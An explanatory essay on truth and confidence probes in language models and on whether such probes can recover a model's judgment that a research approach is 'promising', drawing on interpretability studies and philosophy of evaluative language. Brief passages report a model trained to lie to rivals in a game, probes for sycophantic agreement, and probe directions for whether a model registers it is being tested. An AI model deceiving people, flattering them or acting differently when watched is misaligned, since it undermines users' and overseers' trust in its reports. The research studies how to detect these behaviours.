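# Truth and Confidence Probes Applied to Evaluative Research Claims

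## How truth and confidence probes work

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. A confidence probe uses the same kind of input to estimate how likely the model's own answer is to be right. Researchers train both on material with known answers, such as the statement "Paris is in France" or trivia questions with an answer key. Evaluative claims about research, which rate something as good, bad, worthwhile or promising by some standard, seldom have known answers. For example, "This alignment approach is promising", said about a method for making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, mixes a forecast with values and taste.

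This matters in practice because developers would like AI systems to take over part of the judging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Anthropic's model Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Models do better at designing experiments once somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that the best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

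A model's written comments on a proposal are one source of evidence about how it rates the proposal, but a poor one if training has made the model agreeable. If the rating also shows up in the model's internal activity, a probe might recover it. The probe might equally recover something that only correlates with the rating.

Work on truth probes goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), who used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Using this pattern to answer yes-or-no questions gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own (rebalanced) answers. Critics have since disputed how to interpret the method. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict which questions they would get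 right. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements and showed that a probe trained on one topic could sort true from false on another.

### Training a truth probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called a hidden state or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

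Training a probe starts with labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark generated theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filling in the right country for some statements and a wrong one for others. The researcher runs each statement through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves one layer's hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. Positions in these models can't draw on later ones, so the last position is used because it can collect information from the whole sentence. This gives a vector h for each statement, labelled 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

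The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector as long as h, and w·h multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and a statement's position along that direction is its score. If the direction separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

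A simpler method requires no fitting and sets w to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. In the invented data below, the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is w = (3, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1.5), where w·h = 9, so setting b = −9 puts the boundary there.

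| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | 1 | (5, 3) | 9 | >0.99 |
| Madrid is in Spain | 1 | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | (1, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Tokyo is in Spain | 0 | (2, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Madrid is in France | 0 | (0, 1) | −8 | <0.01 |

A new statement, "Rome is in Italy", with hidden state (3, 1), would score 10 − 9 = 1, and the probe would return 0.73.

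The two methods can give different directions from the same data. If some other feature of the sentences overlaps with truth in the space of hidden states, logistic regression tilts w to cancel that feature's effect. This helps it classify, but w no longer points along the average difference between true and false statements.

### Ranking, calibration and steering

The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The toy data contain nine pairs of a true and a false statement, and the true one scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. If "Madrid is in Spain" had scored −3.5, it would have fallen below "Tokyo is in Spain", and the AUROC would have been 8/9, or about 0.89. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

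AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks claims. Dividing w and b by ten keeps every pair in order but lowers the probability for "Paris is in France" from 0.98 to 0.60. The probabilities can be trusted only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that they match how often claims are true. For example, about 70% of claims given a probability of 70% should turn out true. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes on a forecasting model that estimate whether its forecast will prove right. Two designs ranked forecasts equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated.

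Neither measure shows whether the model uses the direction. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark gave models a Spanish word with a translation and had them complete the line with TRUE or FALSE. They shifted the hidden states of false statements in the true direction and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as firmly as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two classified statements about equally well.

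Steering results can also be ambiguous, because a direction can steer a model's answers without being a reliable classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark also built a difference-of-means direction from non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It classified truth poorly on several datasets but still scored 0.70 on steering. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks hidden states of the model Gemma-2-9B into many component features and ranks them in two ways, by how closely they align with a truth probe and by how strongly they move the model's True-or-False answer. The two top-100 lists share 12 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the overlap is real, but most of the features the probe relies on are not the ones that drive the answer.

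### Confidence probes

A confidence probe can use the same formula as a truth probe, with only the label changed, so that it measures something different. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the formula as p(z = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where z records whether the model's answer was correct.

A truth label depends only on the statement, while a confidence label depends on whether a particular model answered correctly on a particular attempt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment question asking which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow, so the statement "It was York" gets the truth label 0 whichever model processes it. Qwen3-14B answered York, so its confidence label is 0, but a model that answered Glasgow would get 1.

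To make labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from the model and calculated the fraction that were correct. They then trained the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. They retrained the whole model along with an added classifier, so this was not strictly a probe on fixed hidden states. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated on them. Calibration was often poor on other tasks, and the AUROC fell to 0.606 on one that asks for the missing last word of a passage.

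Without changing the model, Xi and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to its hidden state after its written reasoning and just before its answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and how often the answers were correct. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the confidence the models stated in words. When they moved the probe from trivia to mathematics, it could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

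When Xi and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only about 0.65. Most of its predictive power came from separating questions the model usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong. That ability is less useful to someone deciding which of two conflicting verdicts on the same proposal to believe.

### What the labels leave open

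A probe's target, the property its score tracks, may differ from the one the researcher had in mind, because the labels do not distinguish that property from others that vary with it. Suppose every true statement in a training set is widely believed and every false one is not. A researcher who wanted a "widely believed" probe would give the same labels to the same hidden states, and the regression would return the same w and b. Testing on more statements of the same kind cannot show which property the probe tracks, since it would have perfect accuracy in either case.

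Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data, which consisted of simple, uncontroversial statements, could not separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They could rule out the probability of the text as an alternative explanation, because they included statements for which probability does not track truth. The probability that the largest model assigned to the text had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, since a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in".

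Negation shows what goes wrong when such cases are missing. Suppose the first number in the toy hidden states tracks how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris is not in France" might then have the hidden state (4, 2), and the probe would assign it a 0.99 probability of being true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this failure in Llama-3.1-8B. Early-layer probes separated true from false city statements almost perfectly, but when the statements were negated, they scored false ones above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. Middle-layer probes handled both kinds of statement, though truth directions also weakened on claims that take several steps to check.

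In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a case where the ambiguity is complete. In a small game, a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally rounds could be measuring either. Jayabahu tested probes on a model that had learned through reward training to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored an AUROC of 1.000 on rival rounds, so the bit was still recoverable from the model's hidden states. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on the same hidden states, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model no longer encoded the bit. The probe trained on both kinds of round also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

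A probe trained on confidence labels may track how easy a question is in general rather than the model's own confidence, because a question that one model answers correctly is often easy for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of the same design but different training data. On questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted chance of success was 0.46, and the second model's was 0.41. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the gap is small.

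The statement "Paris is in France" is true, widely believed, safe to assert and something a helpful assistant would endorse. A research judgment may have only some of these properties. For example, the claim that an approach will work can be true even when most of the field dismisses it. If a probe is trained only on statements about cities, we can't determine from the training data which of these properties its score tracks.

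### The wording-only baseline

A probe's accuracy might come from surface wording, which is easy to test. Researchers can train a second classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the text, with no access to the language model, and measure how well it predicts the same labels. A probe could match this baseline's accuracy by using surface wording alone.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the check on Marks and Tegmark's datasets. On most of them, a classifier that used only wording scored close to the 50% accuracy of guessing. It got 46% on city statements, 53% on claims about companies, and 65% on Spanish translations, its highest score outside the two sets of number comparisons. On those it got 97% and 99%. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn that from the words alone. The probes' transfer between topics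 is harder to explain by wording. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations got 49%, while the published probes got 97%.

The factual truth probes largely pass, but evaluative text is a harder case because its vocabulary often reveals the verdict. Words like "promising" and "flawed" express a judgment by themselves, whereas the words "Paris" and "France" don't show that pairing them is correct. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.83 at telling whether a text has a positive or negative tone, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states. For toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, word counts alone reach 0.90 to 0.98.

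Probes appear to add even less beyond wording in conversations about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives in to pressure and endorses a user's opinion. The probes scored 0.92 and 0.93 on two models, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 using wording alone. In the second model, nearly everything the probe picked up could have come from phrases of agreement.

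The wording of the prompts used to build a difference-of-means direction can also affect that direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Two directions built from the same phrasing on different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With different phrasings of the same contrast, the similarity fell to 0.37.

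A probe trained on sentences that call research "promising" or "flawed" could therefore score very well by detecting praise instead of truth. Including examples where praise and truth differ is the remedy, as it was for negation and for the game with allies and rivals. "This approach is promising" would have to appear equally often about approaches that deserve the description and approaches that don't, so someone would have to judge which ones deserve it.

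## What the claim "this approach is promising" asserts

To label research approaches as promising or not, a researcher needs to know what "promising" commits a speaker to. One example is the claim "Debate between AIs is a promising approach to oversight". In this approach, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge who knows less than either system picks the winner. Supporters hope that each system will expose the other's errors, so that people can check answers they could not have worked out alone.

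This claim includes forecasts that judges will reach the right answer more often with a debate than without one, that this will still hold when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, and that developers will be willing to pay for the debates. Experiments and later events can settle these forecasts.

The speaker also judges debate by some standard. Debate could be a promising way to prevent disasters but an unpromising way to learn how models work. Even a speaker who cares only about preventing disasters has to weigh several goals. A tool that catches some errors is useful, and a method that catches nearly all of them is more useful, but people disagree about how much more.

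"Promising" also usually means promising compared with something. Debate could easily be better than no oversight and worse than the best rival method. Some of the judgment may be taste, such as a liking for ideas with elegant mathematics. (Researchers also use "taste" for skill at picking good problems, which is partly skill at forecasting.) A colleague who replies "I disagree" could be rejecting any of these parts, and the reply alone doesn't show which.

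### True, likely to succeed, or worth pursuing

The work on debate is based on a hypothesis, roughly that an honest debater has an advantage over a dishonest one. Whether the hypothesis is true, whether the research will produce a working method, and whether anyone should spend the next year on it are separate questions.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires evidence, but a scientist can pursue a theory, by developing and testing it, without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) equate an idea's promise with its pursuit-worthiness, or whether it deserves further work. They point to toy models, such as Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, which scientists think are worth exploring despite knowing that they grossly distort what they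 describe.

Pursuit-worthiness also differs from likely success. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that a research programme certain to solve many problems nobody cares about is less worth pursuing than one with a more important focus. Some projects are also worth doing however they turn out. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Similarly, an experiment on debate could be worth running even if it showed that judges are easy to fool.

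Laudan's test for pursuit, as von Eckardt (1990) states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, is that pursuing a research tradition is rational if it makes faster progress at solving problems than any rival. The test would be convenient for labeling research because past progress is on record, but progress depends partly on how many people are working. Duerr and Fischer note that general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when it lay outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived. If a high rate of progress were necessary, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing during those thirty years.

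Scientists can disagree about a theory's merits even when they use the same criteria. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each is imprecise, and they can conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred system was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion, while Ptolemy's earth-centred system needed two. But calculating a planet's position on a given night took about the same amount of work in both. Ptolemy's system was also more consistent with the physics of the time, which assumed that the earth stood still.

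Lichtenstein accepts most of this but thinks Kuhn understates how much such disputes concern the future. Many astronomers agreed that Copernicus had improved on Ptolemy by removing the equant, a mathematical device they found ugly, but they disagreed about what to do next. Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg built Copernicus's techniques into earth-centred models, while others looked for a new physics that would allow the earth to move. Two researchers could likewise agree about every published result on debate but disagree about whether to keep working on it.

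### Two researchers who agree on the odds

Following the philosopher C. S. Peirce, Nyrup treats pursuit-worthiness as a problem in decision theory. Duerr and Fischer also start from an economic model, in which an evaluator weighs a project's cost against its expected gain, which depends on the value and likelihood of its possible outcomes. Duerr and Fischer doubt that real evaluations can often be reduced to numbers, but an invented numerical example shows where evaluators can disagree.

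Suppose two approaches to oversight require the same resources. Each may end in full success, a partial tool, or nothing. Researchers A and B agree on the probability of each outcome. A values full success at 100 and a partial tool at 5, perhaps because A thinks only a complete solution will help with very capable systems. B values them at 20 and 15. Each researcher multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds the results.

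| | Chance of full success | Chance of a partial tool | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 |
| Approach 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.4 + 12 = 12.4 |

A and B agree on every probability, but A prefers approach 1 and B prefers approach 2 because they value full success and a partial tool differently. Compared with approach 2, approach 1 has a 0.08 higher chance of full success and a 0.30 lower chance of a partial tool, so it scores higher whenever full success is worth more than 0.30 / 0.08 = 3.75 times as much as a partial tool. Full success is worth 20 times as much as a partial tool to A, and about 1.3 times as much to B.

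A's 12.5 and B's 12.4 can't be meaningfully compared, because B could multiply both of B's values by ten and still rank the approaches in the same order. This matters for what Duerr and Fischer call absolute pursuit-worthiness, which is whether an idea is worth pursuing at all. A yes-or-no label needs a cut-off, and each researcher has to set it on their own scale. If both chose 10, A would call only approach 1 promising and B only approach 2.

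New evidence could still lead the two researchers to agree. If experiments raised approach 1's chance of full success from 0.10 to 0.25, B's score for it would rise to 12.5, just above approach 2. Both researchers would then prefer approach 1, even though neither had changed what they value. So experts can agree about a proposal without sharing a standard. A test that uses pairs on which experts mostly agree, such as Baig and colleagues' *TASTE*, probably contains few cases where different weights lead to different answers.

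The example leaves open whether either researcher is wrong. Philosophers have given four main kinds of answer. They developed most of these answers for words like "wrong" and "tasty", but the arguments apply more widely. For instance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, most philosophers who deny that moral judgments describe facts now extend that view to judgments of rationality and value in general.

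### A disguised forecast

Perhaps "promising" is shorthand for a prediction, and calling debate promising means that it has a good chance of working, by some definition of "working". This would explain why people defend such claims with evidence about what will happen and withdraw them when experiments fail. It would also make the claim truth-apt (capable of being true or false) without requiring special evaluative facts.

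The main difficulty goes back to G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903. Moore observed that however fully someone describes a thing in non-moral terms, a competent speaker can still ask whether it is good. Similarly, B can grant that approach 1 has a 0.10 chance of full success and a 0.50 chance of yielding a partial tool, and still ask whether it is promising. If "promising" meant having those chances, the question would make no sense.

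A defender can reply that two expressions may pick out the same property without every competent speaker knowing it. People used "water" for centuries before anyone discovered that water is H2O. This reply weakens Moore's argument, but the defender still has to say which forecast "promising" stands for, and the example offers at least two. Approach 1 is more likely to succeed fully (0.10 against 0.02), while Approach 2 is more likely to produce something useful (0.82 against 0.60). A and B rank the approaches by different forecasts. If each uses "promising" to mean the forecast that matches their ranking, both are right, but they are talking about different things. If "promising" stands for just one of these forecasts, then A or B has misunderstood the word, which is hard to believe of two experts who agree on all the odds.

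A probe based on this reading would need outcomes as labels. Someone would have to specify in advance what counts as success and set a deadline. For example, success could mean that judges who watch debates make half as many errors as judges who don't. An independent panel could then record the result, and historians could do the same for old proposals. But approaches that nobody tried would have no outcomes, and an approach with few people working on it might fail for that reason. A single failure also can't show that an estimate of 0.10 was wrong.

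### True by somebody's standard

Another possibility is that "promising" is incomplete without a standard, as "tall" is until we know whether it describes a child or a basketball player. Contextualism holds that the speaker's own standard completes the claim. If A says that approach 1 is more promising and B says that it is less promising, both claims are true, because each is about how the approach scores by the speaker's own weights. This explains how two well-informed people can say opposite things without either being mistaken, using an ordinary notion of truth.

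Contextualism has trouble explaining why A and B seem to disagree. *Relativism and Disagreement* gives the example of one person who says that carrots are delicious and another who denies it. They appear to contradict each other, but according to contextualism they are making compatible reports about their own tastes. A and B would likewise have nothing to argue about.

Cases like this are examples of what philosophers call faultless disagreement, in which two people seem to disagree although neither has made an error. In *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* the example is Bob, who says that aubergines are tasty, and Margaret, who says that they are not. Relativism is a view designed to fit such cases. *Relativism* (2011) sets out the difference from contextualism as a pair of definitions, which in simplified form are:

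- **Contextualism:** a claim is true if it holds given the facts where the speaker is and the speaker's standard.
- **Relativism:** a claim is true, as judged by some assessor, if it holds given the facts where the speaker is and the assessor's standard.

Suppose A says "Approach 1 is more promising than approach 2". A contextualist holds that this statement is true and that B should admit it. A relativist holds that it is true as judged by A and false as judged by B, so B can properly reject it. If A later adopts B's weights, the relativist expects A to say "I was wrong about approach 1", while the contextualist has to say that the earlier statement was correct, since it concerned the weights A had at the time. People who change their priorities often do say they were wrong, which is some evidence for relativism.

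The relativist view requires an unfamiliar idea of truth. Normally, someone who knows the conditions under which a sentence is true also knows when to assert it, because speakers try to say things that are true. If a sentence is true for one assessor and false for another, it is unclear what a speaker should aim for. *Relativism* treats this as a question that any relativist must answer before the view means anything. There are also alternatives to relativism. Capraru, in *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*, argues that an improved contextualism can explain faultless disagreement while keeping truth non-relative. Philosophers have used faultless disagreement both for and against each of these views, so by itself it probably can't decide between them.

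A and B's disagreement may not be faultless. A funder could reasonably ask A why a partial tool is worth so little, whereas Bob can't be expected to justify liking aubergines. Duerr and Fischer argue that an evaluator's weights should fit that person's general views about science and their judgments of past successes, and that the evaluator should adjust all three until they are consistent. Some weightings would fail this test, but more than one could pass, and they accept that rational evaluators may disagree.

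If contextualism or relativism is right, a label is incomplete without a standard. Suppose researcher A labels the sentence "Approach 1 is more promising than approach 2" as 1 and researcher B labels it as 0. The sentence produces the same hidden state in the model each time, so no probe can match both labels. Researchers could train a separate probe for each evaluator or put the standard into the text, as in "By A's weights, approach 1 is more promising than approach 2." Anyone who knows A's weights and accepts the odds can work out that this sentence's label is 1. A probe trained on such sentences might detect whether the model can apply a standard stated in the text, which is different from detecting the standard the model itself would use.

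A version of this problem arises in designing AI training data. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides subjective texts into two kinds. An ambiguous text lacks information that a reader needs to interpret it. A polyphonic text is clear in meaning but open to several valid judgments, as with "I hate boomers", where people differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. For a contextualist, "debate is promising" from an unknown speaker is ambiguous, and finding out who said it would settle the label. For a relativist it is polyphonic, and a dataset should keep every assessor's label. Khurana and colleagues warn that taking a majority vote discards this information, but also that some differences between labellers are mistakes caused by inattention or misread instructions, and that a good dataset needs a way to tell these from real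 differences in perspective.

### An expression of attitude

Expressivists hold that the claim mainly expresses an attitude. On their view, someone who calls debate promising is backing it, much as a fan backs a team by cheering. A cheer is neither true nor false, unlike the statement "I approve of debate", which reports the speaker's attitude and is true or false in the ordinary way.

The best argument for expressivism is that evaluations are connected to action. If a funder called debate very promising but had no inclination to support it, colleagues would doubt that the funder meant it. According to a view that goes back to David Hume, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If so, and if a sincere evaluation moves people by itself, it must be at least partly a desire or something like one. Expressivism also explains the dispute between A and B, who share all the relevant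 beliefs about the odds but disagree about what to do. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude.

However, calling research promising is less closely tied to action than this suggests. A chemist can sincerely call a line of work in linguistics promising and feel no urge to act on it. An expressivist can answer that the attitude expressed is approval of someone doing the work, but that approval has a much weaker link to motivation than the one the argument started with.

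A more serious objection concerns longer sentences. Consider this argument:

1. If debate is promising, the lab should fund it.
2. Debate is promising.
3. So the lab should fund it.

The argument is plainly valid, but someone who asserts only its first line isn't endorsing debate and may think it hopeless. If "debate is promising" gets its meaning from the approval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the second line and something else, or nothing, in the first, so the conclusion no longer follows. This is the Frege–Geach problem. Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, illustrates it with A. J. Ayer's theory, on which "stealing money is wrong" means something like "dammit, stealing money!" The usual ways of working out what a complex sentence means depend on what would make its parts true, and nothing would make "dammit, stealing money!" true.

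Simon Blackburn replied with a programme called quasi-realism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) defines as the attempt to explain every feature of moral talk that looks factual without assuming that it describes facts. On this account, the first line might express disapproval of combining support for debate with opposition to the funding. Anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third then has attitudes that clash. Blackburn thinks that if explanations like this work for enough of ordinary reasoning, expressivists will have earned the right to call evaluations true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* reports critics' objection that a person with clashing attitudes may be in a practical muddle without having contradicted themselves.

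Allan Gibbard worked out a more systematic version. He represents a judgment by the combinations of facts and norms it rules out, where norms are rules about what to do. We can apply his method to the two researchers by treating their weights as norms. Suppose approach 1's chance of full success is either 0.10 or 0.25, with everything else as before. There are then four combinations, and the judgment "approach 1 is more promising than approach 2" rules out just one.

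| Approach 1's chance of full success | With A's weights | With B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12.5 against 6: compatible | 9.5 against 12.4: ruled out |
| 0.25 | 27.5 against 6: compatible | 12.5 against 12.4: compatible |

Someone who accepts the judgment has to reject B's weights if they learn that the chance is 0.10, and has to believe that the chance is 0.25 if they share B's weights. The judgment therefore has logical connections to beliefs and to norms without being a belief about either alone. This also helps with the Frege–Geach problem, because an "if" sentence can rule out combinations in the same way.

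The table also shows why a label for the attitude can't serve as a label for a forecast. A probe for the attitude would need labels recording whether a particular evaluator backs the approach, and only that evaluator's behaviour or sincere report can show this. Decisions about what to fund or work on would be better evidence than praise, which commits the evaluator to nothing. Labels from A's decisions would train a probe for what A backs. To study the model's own attitude, if it has one, researchers would need labels from the model's choices.

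### A fact that holds whatever anyone's standard

The last possibility is that debate either deserves further work or doesn't, whatever weights anyone has. If so, at least one of A and B has misjudged how much a partial tool is worth. Philosophers call this view realism. It handles the Frege–Geach problem easily, since "debate is promising" describes the same state of affairs wherever it appears in an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes that realists often cite their opponents' trouble with this problem in support of their own view. Realism also fits how researchers argue. They give reasons for their weights and treat changing them as correcting an error, though relativists can explain the latter too.

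Some standards seem better than others. For example, a researcher who gave no weight to whether a theory fits the evidence would be making a mistake. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling the criteria of theory choice "values" or "virtues" for a related reason. It argues that these words suggest scientists choose the criteria freely, so that two people with opposite values could both be right.

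The objection to realism is that nobody has said what the fact consists in or how to detect it. Gibbard describes two people who fully understand the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They may still disagree about which choice is rational, and there seems to be no further fact that would settle the disagreement. Similarly, A and B could run every possible experiment on both approaches and still value a partial tool differently.

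A result in decision theory suggests that it is hard to derive the correct ranking from the criteria that scientists share. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains how Samir Okasha adapted a theorem that Kenneth Arrow had proved about voting. Okasha showed that if each criterion ranks the competing theories from best to worst, no rule can combine these rankings into one overall ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. A and B avoid this problem because they use numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out, but their disagreement is about those numbers.

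Realism would require labels that record the correct verdict, but there is no answer key to take them from. The nearest substitute may be the judgment of people who resemble Duerr and Fischer's ideal scientist, who knows all the relevant science, shares the aims of science and reasons perfectly. The closer real evaluators come to this ideal, the more their judgment counts. Duerr and Fischer expect such evaluators mostly to agree, because they will have learned what good work looks like from the same famous successes, such as special relativity and Bohr's model of the atom. AI oversight is a young field with fewer agreed successes to learn from, so its experts may agree less. Where they agree, a probe trained on their verdicts might track expert opinion instead of whether the approach is promising, for the same reason that a probe trained on statements about cities might track what is widely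 believed.

### Why calling the claim "true" doesn't settle its label

Asking labellers whether it is true that debate is promising wouldn't avoid these problems, and minimalism about truth explains why. According to minimalists, to say "it is true that debate is promising" is to say no more than "debate is promising". The word "true" is still useful for endorsing or rejecting claims without repeating them, as in "None of the claims in Sally's report are true". But on this view, there is no substantial property that all true sentences share and all false ones lack.

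An expressivist who is also a minimalist can say it is true that debate is promising, because this expresses the same approval as saying that debate is promising. We can therefore learn little about which of the four readings is correct from whether people call evaluative claims true.

The claim "this approach is promising" doesn't specify what a labeller should check. Suppose a dataset's instructions are to write 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Given "Approach 1 is more promising than approach 2", one labeller might write 1 and another 0, and both would have followed the instructions. The same instructions work well for "Paris is in France" only because labellers already agree on how to check where Paris is. To get consistent labels for research judgments, whoever writes the instructions has to specify which outcomes count, how much weight each gets and what the approach is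 being compared with.

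## When an internal state counts as believing an evaluative claim

Suppose a laboratory writes precise instructions, collects consistent labels for research judgments, and trains a probe that predicts those labels well. The probe's score might track the model's belief that an approach is promising, its liking for the approach, or its information about what experts say. To tell which, we need an account of what makes an internal state a belief.

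Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a different degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they think. A language model can't receive the payment, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

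### The requirements applied to research judgments

Accuracy means that the beliefs we read off are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. We require it because beliefs are worth attributing only if they help explain why the model performs well, and true beliefs do that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but we assume nothing about their views on monetary policy. They therefore leave debated claims out of the test, such as whether string theory is the right framework for quantum gravity.

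"Debate is promising" also has to be left out, for an additional reason. A question about string theory may have a correct answer that nobody knows yet, but a labeller can't say what would count as a correct answer about debate without choosing which outcomes matter and how to weight them. Researchers could still test accuracy on the forecasts inside the claim. For the rest of the claim, they would have to rely on accuracy about other subjects, such as cities, and hope that the same representation covers research judgments.

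Uniformity requires that a single way of decoding the hidden states should work across subjects, so that a probe trained where answers are known can read beliefs where they aren't. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because a model could track truth differently for every subject, but nobody could then find its beliefs about a new one. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, where the truth direction differed even between plain and negated statements about cities. Evaluative claims differ from plain factual statements more than negated ones do, and probes trained on moral statements are the nearest test of whether uniformity extends to them.

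Even a direction that worked for both factual and evaluative claims might not track belief. A model trained as an assistant could have a single direction that tracks whether it would endorse a claim if asked, and "Paris is in France" and "debate is promising" might both score high on it. This wouldn't surprise a minimalist about truth, who thinks that calling either claim true does little more than endorse it.

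Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Credences should also stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. The same tests apply to evaluative claims, so the credences in "debate is promising" and "debate is not promising" should add up to 1. The credences in "debate is promising" and "debate is unpromising" don't have to, because a middling approach may be neither, and low credences in both could be correct.

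Comparisons should be transitive. Someone who believes that debate is more promising than interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and that interpretability is more promising than monitoring should also believe that debate is more promising than monitoring. If their credences in the first two claims are 0.9 and 0.8, their credence in the third must be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If a probe returned 0.5 for the third claim, the three credences would be incoherent, regardless of which claims are true.

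### A coherent ranking that is not a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, satisfy it nearly as well. Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem that supports a similar conclusion. Preferences can also be coherent.

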